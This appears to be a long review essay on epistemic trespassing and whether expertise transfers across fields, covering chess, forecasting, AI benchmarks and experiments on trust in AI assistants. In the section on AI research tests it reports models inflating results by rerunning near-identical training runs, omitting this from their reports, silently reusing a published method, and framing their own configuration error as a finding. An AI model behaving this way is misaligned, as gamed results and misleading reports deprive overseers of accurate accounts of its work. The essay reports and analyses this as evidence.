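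Ballantyne argues that experts who recognise that they lack another field's evidence or skills have a reason to be less confident, unless they can show that they have broken no rule of good judgment. Ignoring some evidence can be acceptable, as when a mechanic with a reliable five-minute test for an engine problem skips another test that takes several hours. But a trespasser who knows that a question is hybridized has reason to doubt that her own field's methods are enough to answer it.

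An expert who speaks outside her field might defend herself by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne accepts this defence for dismissing astrology, whose practitioners have skills he lacks but no reliable method. However, experts easily dismiss fields they don't understand, and finding out that a field is worthless usually takes considerable effort. She might instead say that evidence from her own field settles the question, but then she would need to explain why specialists are still arguing about it.

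Ballantyne expects that experts who judge questions outside their field will most often defend themselves by saying that their skills transfer. He suggests that the biologist Richard Dawkins relies on a similar defence when judging arguments about God's existence. But research on learning indicates that skills become less useful the further people move from the setting where they acquired them. Applying general rules of good thinking also requires background knowledge. For example, an outsider trying to consider both sides of a medical controversy may not know the other side's best evidence. Even if their skills transfer, outsiders still need to learn the new field's evidence.

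The trespasser also has no track record in the new field to show whether her expertise has transferred. Ballantyne compares her to a classically trained pianist who has never studied jazz but claims he can play like Oscar Peterson. The sensible response is to ask him to play some jazz. His classical concerts are not enough evidence, because small changes of subject or setting have prevented transfer in experiments.

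Ballantyne therefore thinks trespassers should either acquire expertise in the other field or stop holding confident opinions on hybridized questions. They may still investigate such questions and make conditional claims about what would follow if another field established some fact. He also suggests getting an "easement", the legal term for a right to cross someone else's land, by having a colleague from the other field examine the trespasser's answer. If the colleague thinks it sounds right, the answer becomes more reasonable. But the trespasser then has to know that the colleague represents the field fairly, which is close to the layperson's original problem.

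Ballantyne leaves open how much less confident experts should be when they judge questions outside their field. The correlation between skill in their own field and skill in the other would give a starting point, if anyone knew it.

### Where one field ends and another begins

Some critics of Ballantyne think that neighbouring fields share enough for an expert in one to speak with some authority in another. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the blood specialist in charge of the patient's care rejects the plan because the patient cannot absorb enough food to support recovery. The blood specialist can responsibly overrule an oncologist on a cancer treatment because she understands the treatment in outline and knows more about the patient's overall condition. On this view, experts gradually lose authority as questions get further from their field. A hospital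 lawyer can speak with authority on how the hospital's policy defines brain death, but not on how to set a ventilator.

Much of this disagreement is about where to draw the boundaries between fields. Ballantyne accepts that these boundaries are blurry and that a field can consist of a very narrow set of questions. By his definition, the blood specialist is not trespassing if she has the evidence and skills to answer this question. But he still thinks experts who answer a question from another field should start by doubting themselves, while his critics would start by presuming that experts in closely related fields are competent.

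Pauling's case shows the risk in that presumption, because the knowledge two fields share may not cover the claim in question. Chemistry and medicine share much knowledge about what vitamins do in the body, so a great chemist might have seemed well placed to judge vitamin C. But only trials with patients can show whether it cures colds, and Pauling won neither of his prizes for work of that kind.

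Noahpinion's critical blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The worry is reasonable because a profession can claim a subject without being able to answer the main questions in it. Ballantyne's definition of an expert does not require being right. He counts Isaac Newton as an expert on the physics of his day because Newton had the evidence and skills then available, even though many of his views were mistaken. Goldman's stricter definition requires a substantial body of true beliefs.

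A scholar of a country's politics who predicts the country's next twenty years is not trespassing, because she is speaking within her field. But Tetlock's results give listeners little more reason to defer to her prediction than to an outsider's.

General-purpose AI systems are hard to place in this debate because they have no obvious home field. A language model trained on the literature of many fields may draw on more of the published evidence than any single specialist. But it may not interpret that evidence well, and its success in mathematics does not show that it can do so in medicine or history. Under Lange's track-record argument, a system's field might be the kinds of question on which someone has tested it.

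### What trespassers do wrong

Other replies concern the rules that trespassers break. Ballantyne's principle applies to experts who recognise that they lack another field's evidence or skills, but Pauling apparently never recognised that he lacked them. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) argues that a good account should explain what is wrong with trespassing even when trespassers don't acknowledge what they are doing, and should connect the wrong to their being experts.

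That second requirement is hard to meet by pointing only to missing evidence, since a person with no expertise who praises vitamin C lacks the same evidence. One difference is the effect on listeners. Few people would take medical advice from a stranger, but Pauling's prizes gave them an apparent reason to believe him. If this is the main problem, an expert can mislead people about how much trust she deserves even when her claim happens to be true.

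Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more sympathetic to trespassers in one respect, because they argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a justified trespasser must also know when and to whom to defer. This means taking the field's opinions and the shape of its debates very seriously, and being cautious about dissent. Such know-how comes largely from long experience in the field, so trespassers almost always lack it. By this standard, Pauling was at fault even if he understood every medical paper he read, because he treated the rejection of his views as a sign of fraud. Levy and Varley's conclusion is close to Ballantyne's, although they rely on a different rule.

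The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes that experts who speak outside their field should say they are not speaking as experts when listeners might reasonably take their words for expert testimony. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, argues that this rule does not suit courts, which admit expert witnesses because of their expertise. He would forbid these witnesses to make any claim outside their area that normally only a qualified expert could make. He also thinks judges, lawyers and jurors can often reliably identify moderate and severe trespassing from a witness's credentials and track record.

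Satta's main example is the case of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat twice in a guard's face during an attempted escape in 1988. A jury convicted him of attempted murder, which in Texas requires an act that could have caused death, although saliva does not transmit HIV. Two of the prosecution's three expert witnesses testified that people had already caught the virus through saliva. One was a psychologist with no training in medicine, and the other was an orthopaedic surgeon who had begun researching AIDS on her own. A defence witness, a professor of internal medicine and microbiology who directed research on HIV infections, testified that nobody had ever shown such transmission. An appeals court upheld the conviction because the jury had chosen to believe the witnesses who said saliva could transmit HIV.

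The psychologist's and surgeon's backgrounds were in the trial record, so Satta can plausibly argue that people in the courtroom could have identified them as trespassers. The verdict suggests that the jurors missed this or gave it little weight, but they may not have relied on those two witnesses at all. The prosecution's third expert, an infectious disease physician, put the chance of transmission at "low but certainly not zero". The professor had done research on HIV, while nothing in the record showed that the physician had. Jurors would have had to notice this much subtler difference to see why the professor was the better guide.

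## Whether skill carries over: measurements of people and AI systems

When a classical pianist says he can play jazz, Ballantyne's answer is to ask him to play some. For half a century, psychologists and economists have similarly tested whether chess players' skill carries over to other tasks. Chess suits these tests because ratings measure skill accurately and many people believe the game trains the mind for other things.

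### Chess players away from the board

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three placed only a few correctly.

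Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember positions well because they have learned to recognise thousands of common groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and not because they have unusually good memories. A master can remember a castled king and the pawns around it as one item. Random positions contain few such groups. Chase and Simon's sample of three players was small, and Gobet and Simon later found that stronger players keep a slight advantage on random positions. But a few familiar groups appear in random positions by chance, so this finding also fits the explanation. If much of a master's skill is pattern recognition, it should help with another task only to the extent that the same patterns appear there.

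Strong players might still be better than average at reasoning in general. Burgoyne and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. By the formula given earlier, a player three standard deviations above average in chess should be about 0.7 standard deviations above average in fluid reasoning. That is better than roughly three people in four, whereas only one person in 740 plays chess that well.

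The correlation was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. Selection may explain part of this difference, since ranked players vary less in skill. The correlation for the whole population, including people who never play, could therefore be higher than 0.24.

Children who reason well may be more likely to take up chess and keep playing, so a correlation also doesn't show that chess improves reasoning. In *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, Sala and Gobet (2016) combined 24 studies of chess lessons. Pupils who took the lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than other pupils on tests of mathematics, reading and general cognitive ability. But almost none of the studies gave the other pupils a different new activity, so the gains could have come from the excitement of doing something new or from extra attention.

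In a 2017 review, *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet found that chess lessons showed less benefit in better-designed studies, and almost none when the comparison group had an activity of its own. Music lessons and memory training showed the same pattern. Jerrim and colleagues found a similar result in a trial in 100 English primary schools. A year after the chess lessons ended, pupils who had taken them did no better in mathematics than pupils who had not.

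### Chess players in economic games

Looking several moves ahead seems more likely to be useful elsewhere than remembering positions. Economists have tested this with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. In a typical version with six moves, the first player can stop at once for 4, leaving 1 for the other player. If both always pass, they end with 256 and 64.

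On the last move, the second player gets 128 by stopping and only 64 by passing, so she should stop. The first player would then get 32, so he should stop one move earlier and take 64. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move and implies that the first player should stop immediately, but most people pass.

*Field Centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) reports that when highly ranked chess players played the centipede game, 69% of them stopped at the first opportunity, which is the game's theoretical solution. Every grandmaster who moved first did so. These results suggested that chess players had carried their habit of calculating ahead into a game played for money. But students playing against chess players also came close to the theoretical solution. The students had not become better at reasoning, so their choices must have depended partly on what they expected their opponents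 to do.

Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011), in *Checkmate*, ran the centipede game with world-class chess players and got nearly the opposite result. The players almost never stopped at the first move. The researchers argued that the game is a poor test of working backwards, because passing is sensible for someone who expects the other player to pass too.

They therefore added a game in which good play does not depend on such guesses. In Race to 100, players take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. If they may add anything from 1 to 10, a player who brings the total to 89 is sure to win, because the opponent must leave it between 90 and 99. By the same logic, 78, 67 and so on down to 1 are also winning totals, so the first player should start with 1. Many of the chess players worked this out, but their performance in this game was not systematically related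 to their choices in the centipede game.

Nobody has fully explained why similar players behaved so differently in the two studies. Race to 100 closely resembles a chess endgame, with two opponents, fixed rules and a guaranteed win for anyone who calculates far enough, so success in it is weak evidence of general strategic ability. The centipede game is a little more like real negotiation, since a player has to judge what another person will do. The researchers disagree about both how chess masters behave in the centipede game and which behaviour would show good reasoning.

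### Forecasters on other subjects and longer horizons

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock tested whether knowing a subject makes people better at forecasting it. He collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They did little better on questions within their speciality than on questions outside it. Their forecasting skill therefore carried over from one subject to another, but it was slight, and simple statistical extrapolations beat them.

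How the experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than what they specialised in. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory. The second group did especially badly on long-range questions in their own fields, perhaps because their knowledge gave them more arguments for what they already believed.

Tetlock later found people who forecast consistently well. From 2011, he and his colleagues ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers answered questions about world events, and they named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report a correlation of about 0.65 between people's accuracy in one year and the next, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their place in the top group. The questions ranged from elections to exchange rates to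 wars, so their skill worked across subjects. However, most of the questions had answers within a year.

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics to forecast risks to humanity over the rest of the century. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting Existential Risks* that the median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuading others, but their forecasts hardly converged.

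The organisers had also included short-run questions, partly hoping to learn whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts that could be checked by then. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and accuracy on the short-run questions was not correlated with views on long-run risk. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached that standard in July 2025.

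This null result is weak evidence, because a few dozen questions cannot separate skilled people from lucky ones very well, particularly when almost everyone in the tournament was there because of a good record or specialist knowledge. Even a clear result would have shown only what good forecasters believe about 2100. If the most accurate short-run forecasters had all thought extinction unlikely, the organisers still could not have checked whether they were right, because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

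### Evidence of general ability in AI systems

AI systems that do well on one task tend to do well on others, more so than the research on chess would suggest. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the scores of dozens of language models on benchmarks, or standard tests, of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and found that a single underlying factor explained roughly four fifths of the variation. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still find it useful to reduce a system's abilities to one number. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses it to represent AI progress as a whole and describes it as covering more than 40 benchmarks.

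The method behind the index, which Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is much like the single-ability model that Dreyfuss and Raux described, and it could not summarise the scores well if ability in different domains were unrelated.

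General-purpose language models can now direct robots, which a chess engine could not do. This is weaker evidence that skill carries over between domains if developers included a lot of material about robots and simulated worlds in training.

Correlations between benchmarks may also exaggerate how well one score predicts another. Developers have used more computing power and better methods each year, so a model from 2026 beats a model from 2024 at almost everything. That produces a high correlation across all models, but a person choosing an adviser today chooses among recent models. These all have high scores, like the members of the club in the earlier example, so their small differences on the index are much less useful for predicting which will do better at a particular job.

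A more direct test is to train a model in one domain and measure it in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 models trained for reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other kinds of task. The researchers then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies that learned by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, also improved in other domains, but those that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost some of their general ability.

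The experiment used a fairly small model, and training methods have changed since. But it shows that two systems can have equally good records in mathematics that differ in how well they predict performance in other domains. Someone who knows only the mathematics scores can't tell these systems apart. The result also gives some reason to expect skill to carry over in the systems now proving famous theorems, to the extent that their developers trained them with rewards rather than imitation, though the experiment tested only domains with answers that researchers could score.

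### Uneven ability at similar overall scores

Models with similar overall scores on the index can differ by domain. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. These gaps are modest. Epoch estimates that the best overall score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the six points between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores correspond to about five months of progress.

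*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, using a different test set of 206 tasks from 11 areas, including chip design, law, finance and biology. The model came top overall but did badly at software engineering. A customer who chose it for programming because it led the overall ranking would have made a mistake, even though programming is one of the easiest domains in which to check answers and train a model.

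The differences can be larger on ordinary professional work. Epoch tested AI systems on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026, the top-scoring systems, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%, and every piece of work would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted it.

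The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as programming and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, but it made a chart that was too crowded to read easily.

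A month later, Epoch tested the next versions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks, although the two were roughly tied on the index. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

In the model with two domains, two systems with the same index score have the same expected score on Epoch's tasks, so the whole 17-point gap comes from what the index does not capture, plus luck in the testing. If each system's score varies independently around its expected value with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two systems has a standard deviation of s√2. For 17 points to be a typical gap, s would have to be about 12 points. One pair of systems is a very poor basis for an estimate, particularly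 a pair that attracted attention because the gap was large. The previous versions had also scored about the same on both measures. But the pair is enough to show that a tie on the index doesn't guarantee similar work.

### Research without an answer key

Developers and forecasters particularly want to know whether AI systems can do AI research, since that could speed up all further progress. Systems already do well on parts of it that are scored automatically, such as making a small model train faster. Two studies from 2026 tested whether this success extends to a complete research project.

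*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch asked two AI models to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Most of that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

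Fable 5 and Sol both inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Their working notes show that they understood this would make a useless method look better, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. The models failed to find a good method because they lacked competence, and their misleading reports were a separate problem. A reader who trusted the reports because of the models' programming record would have missed both problems.

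Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper scored higher but still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the best result by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several experiments gave disappointing results.

A lack of feedback does not easily explain these failures. The models had a number to improve and could measure it as often as their computing budget allowed, which is close to the conditions Karpathy says suit AI training. They lacked a good new idea, and the newer models' results suggest that they also struggled to carry out a known one. A system with an excellent record elsewhere can perform poorly even in a domain where answers are easy to check.

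Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also removed the automatic score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a submission to a leading conference. In this method, which Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluation, each agent works on a question whose answer is not on the internet, and the grader is an expert who has worked on the same question for months.

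The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer complained that one agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. The other agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five hours.

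AI reviewers also repeatedly criticized both agents' work, finding many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept to the same unpromising approach. They finished with more than half of the money for using the model unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that these agents, unlike the models in Epoch's experiment, had hidden or misrepresented their results.

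Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve people who work on AI research, evaluation and policy to predict its results. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors, which did not happen. The same group gave a median probability of 30% that the papers would be good enough for at least a weak acceptance. Even people who study these systems professionally had trouble predicting which parts of a project the systems would do well.

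Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not specific to one model. Companies have since released more capable models, so the results are already a poor guide to what the best systems can do. They are better evidence that a system can be good at engineering without being good at choosing what to investigate.

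### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasting is one of the clearest cases of AI ability extending beyond mathematics and programming. The platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI systems on questions about world events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten best bots trailed ten professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last gap is small enough to be due to chance.

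The choice of bots made a large difference. All 274 bots combined scored 12 points per question below the professionals, and people took the top four places in the individual ranking. Someone who read in a newspaper that AI had matched professional forecasters, and then consulted whichever chatbot was at hand, would be relying on other systems' track record.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives an account of changing his mind on the subject. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they did not seem able to generate new insights. He now thinks their solutions to open mathematical problems have disposed of that objection. On its own, this would be a risky step from one domain to another. But he also had forecasting scores to go by, including an announcement from the Forecasting Research Institute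 in July 2026 that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but anyone can inspect the rankings.

These records cover questions that resolve soon enough to score. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has shown that even a good human record on such questions has so far been little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to believe. There is no comparable test for bots.

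### A gap that may be growing

The studies above are good evidence for the gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between verifiable and open-ended tasks. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would need to measure performance on both kinds of task at several dates, using comparable scales, and open-ended evaluations are too new for that. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with better models.

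The few comparisons over time give mixed evidence about the gap between mathematics and open-ended work. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The best score on the remaining work tasks, which include open-ended judgment, then rose rapidly, from 65% to 82% between October and November 2026. But AI systems improved so quickly at mathematics over the same months that the gap could still have grown.

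### Every measurement needed a way of grading

All the results in this section depend on someone being able to grade the answers. Chase and Simon counted pieces, Tetlock waited to see whether forecast events happened, and benchmark designers wrote answer keys. Epoch, like Kirgis and colleagues, graded work that had no key, but this required people who already knew how to do the work well and would spend days reading it. The results therefore show how skill carries over between domains where grading is possible. Applying them to a domain where answers can't be checked assumes that the same pattern holds there.

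Grading also becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which a leading AI conference had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted ones. About half the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective.

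Unreliable grades make skills look less related than they are. If only half the variation in the grades for one skill reflects real differences in quality, the measured correlation will be the true one multiplied by the square root of one half, so 0.8 will appear as 0.57. Inconsistent grading could therefore account for some of the apparent failure of skill to carry over into open-ended work. It cannot explain why GPT-6.2 Astra trails a person at a task where the person's answer is plainly better, but it is a reason not to treat correlations based on expert ratings as precise.

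AI graders would be cheaper, but someone has to establish that they are accurate. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted either paper, and the human experts agreed with them. Since both papers were bad, this agreement could mean that the AI reviewers recognise quality or that they reject everything. One external AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. In Epoch's tests, models also preferred their own work to better work by people.

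Trusted grading may not keep up with what AI systems can attempt. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for the evaluation organisation METR, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

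## Experiments on how people carry trust from one task to another

Skill carries over between some tasks but not others, so trusting an adviser because of success at a different task may be right or badly wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of trust in other people for a century. Experiments on trust in AI systems are much newer, and they have found that distrust, like trust, can spread from one task to another.

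### The halo effect

In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined the ratings that army officers gave their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. Ratings for different qualities correlated more strongly than he thought the qualities themselves could. For one set of raters, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence and 0.39 with leadership. He concluded that an officer's general opinion of each man influenced every specific rating, an effect he called a halo. But he had no independent measurements of the men, so he could not say how much of each correlation was real.

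For *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews with the same lecturer, who spoke English with a Belgian accent. He answered warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm interview mostly liked his appearance, mannerisms and accent, while those who saw the cold one mostly found them irritating. The students did not realise that their general opinion of him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold interview believed the opposite, that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

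An accent is a matter of taste, and a listener loses little by disliking one. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, tested whether a halo also affects whom people consult when they want a correct answer. They had 97 Americans learn by trial and error which coloured shapes were "blaps". Between shapes, the participants agreed or disagreed with political statements, such as a claim that lowering the voting age would get young people interested in politics.

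After each answer, participants saw the response of one of four sources. They believed the sources were earlier participants, but the sources were computer programs. Two gave the right answer for about 80% of the shapes, and two for about half, which is no better than guessing. One source in each pair usually shared the participant's political opinions, and the other usually didn't. Participants then rated each source's competence with shapes from 0 to 100. The researchers repeated the experiment with another 101 people.

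| Right about shapes | Agreed on politics | Rated competence with shapes | Same rating in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75 | 72 |
| 50% | 80% | 69 | 67 |
| 80% | 20% | 63 | 62 |
| 50% | 20% | 56 | 58 |

Political agreement raised a source's rating about twice as much as being right about the shapes did. As a result, participants thought the like-minded guesser was better at the task than the accurate source who disagreed with them politically.

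Participants then classified new shapes, with a bonus promised for good performance, and could choose which of two sources to consult. With no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time. In the first experiment, they chose the like-minded guesser 30% of the time and the accurate opponent 24%. The gap was smaller in the repeat, 27% against 23%, and could have been due to chance. Political agreement also had less effect once people had heard the advice. When the accurate opponent contradicted them, participants in the first experiment changed their answer 58% of the time, about as often as they did for the like-minded guesser.

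Nobody told the participants which political opinions were correct, so political agreement is not a track record. But people who are sure of their own opinions may count each agreement as a right answer and conclude that the source has good judgment in general.

These results may overstate how much politics matters. The researchers kept only participants who could reliably say which sources were more politically similar to them, but did not require them to have noticed which sources were good with shapes. The similarity requirement excluded 57 of the original 154 people and 85 of 186 in the repeat.

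### Whom people choose to copy

People seem to make better choices when they can see where a reputation came from. In *Trusting the experts*, Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) studied prestige, the respect and attention people freely give to someone they consider successful. They had 397 people play an online quiz in small groups, with questions on geography, art history, identifying languages and estimating weights. On each question, players could answer for themselves or copy someone in their group.

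During the first 60 questions, players who wanted to copy someone could see how the others had scored on that topic, so a player many people copied had probably done well. During the last 40, the scores were hidden. Players could see only how often others had copied each person, and had to choose which version of this count to look at.

Participants overwhelmingly preferred the count for the current topic to the count for all topics together, although the overall count was based on more questions. They also preferred the overall count to the count for a different topic, and relied on success in a different topic only when the alternative was a list of random player numbers.

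This order of preference was sensible. In an earlier quiz on the same topics, people's scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.78 between two rounds on one topic, and at 0.24 to 0.6 between different topics. Given the correlations between topics, a player two standard deviations above average in geography should be about 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations above average in another topic. The players could not have calculated this, because nobody told them the correlations or even whether their own answers were right.

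However, the quiz made the choice easy by labelling each count with its topic. Outside the laboratory, people may know that someone is famous without knowing exactly why. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White suggested that evolution may have favoured copying successful people's habits in general, because it is hard to work out which ones made them successful. This would make prestigious people influential outside their own field.

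The evidence from real communities is mixed. *The Big Man Mechanism*, a review of research on prestige, describes a study of university sports teams in which people sought out prestigious members for advice on many topics. Brand and colleagues describe several studies that found narrower effects. In one, children aged three and four copied an adult's choice of object if bystanders had paid attention to that adult during an earlier task with objects, but not if the earlier task had been about food. In a Tsimane community in Bolivia, a man's prestige was unrelated to his knowledge of medicinal plants and depended more on whether he held a formal position. Formal position also mattered more in chess and kayaking clubs in Cornwall. Holding a formal position may therefore bring someone respect that has little to do with what they know.

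### One assistant on three tasks

With a general-purpose AI system, there may be no label to show that a reputation comes from a different field. Biswas and colleagues had 240 Americans work through three tasks with a simulated assistant, in random order, with ten questions in each task. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time when looking for grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

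On each of the 7,200 trials, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. Participants whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about three points higher, or four points in a simpler analysis. After adjustment for this carryover, participants expected about the same accuracy on all three tasks, although the assistant's actual accuracy differed by up to 60 points between tasks.

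But the assistant's performance may not have caused all of this carry-over, because some people trust machines more than others. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in automation before the experiment, and each additional point on its five-point scale went with a starting belief about eight points higher. People who trust machines will tend to give high estimates both at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if they learn nothing from the first.

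The order of the tasks was random, so chance determined whether someone had just seen the assistant do well or badly, which allows a better test. Each additional ten points of accuracy on the previous task raised the starting belief on the next by 0.9 points. People who had just watched the assistant get 90% of the picture questions right therefore began about five points higher than people who had just watched it get 30% of the grammar questions right.

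That figure is not directly comparable with the three to four points, because a ten-point change in accuracy probably changed people's beliefs by less than ten points. If beliefs changed half as much as accuracy did, a ten-point change in belief on one task would carry over as about 1.8 points on the next. Another analysis compared each person only with themselves and found a carry-over of 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but this method tends to underestimate carry-over when there are only two comparisons per person. Together, the analyses suggest that the assistant's performance on one task did affect what people expected on the next, but by less than the main result implies.

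A small change in belief has a small effect on behaviour. A belief ten points higher raised the odds of handing a question to the assistant by about 20%, so a five-point head start would raise them by about 10%. People who were confident in their own ability handed over fewer questions.

### Human projection

Biswas and colleagues measured how much trust people carry over from one task to another. To explain which successes and failures affect it most, Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people judge an AI as they would a person, by assuming that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. They call this human projection.

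The explanation begins with a reasonable way of judging people. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 20%. Solving a hard problem raises the probability that the student is strong from 50% to 75%, but solving an easy one raises it only to 54%. Failing a hard problem lowers it to 33%, and failing an easy one to 20%. Success on a hard problem and failure on an easy one are therefore the most informative results.

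The next step is to apply this reasoning to an AI, which requires some idea of what the AI finds hard. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, the difficulty that someone believes a task has for the AI is

λδH + (1 − λ)δA

where δH is the task's difficulty for people and δA is its real difficulty for the AI. The number λ is the degree of projection. If it is 0, the person judges the AI's difficulties correctly, and if it is 1, the person assumes they are exactly the same as a human's.

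Dreyfuss and Raux asked 222 people to predict how a random person would do on school mathematics problems, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT 3.5 would do. For every ten-point increase in the percentage of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their predictions by about 6.5 percentage points for a person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. They expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. ChatGPT's success did not depend on how difficult the problems were for humans, so participants overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

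Participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and revised their prediction for another. Seeing it succeed raised their expectations more when the problem was hard for people, and seeing it fail lowered them more when the problem was easy for people. The effect of difficulty was about twice as large for successes as for failures. By these estimates, solving a problem that 80% of people get wrong would raise expectations by about 11 points more than solving one that 10% get wrong.

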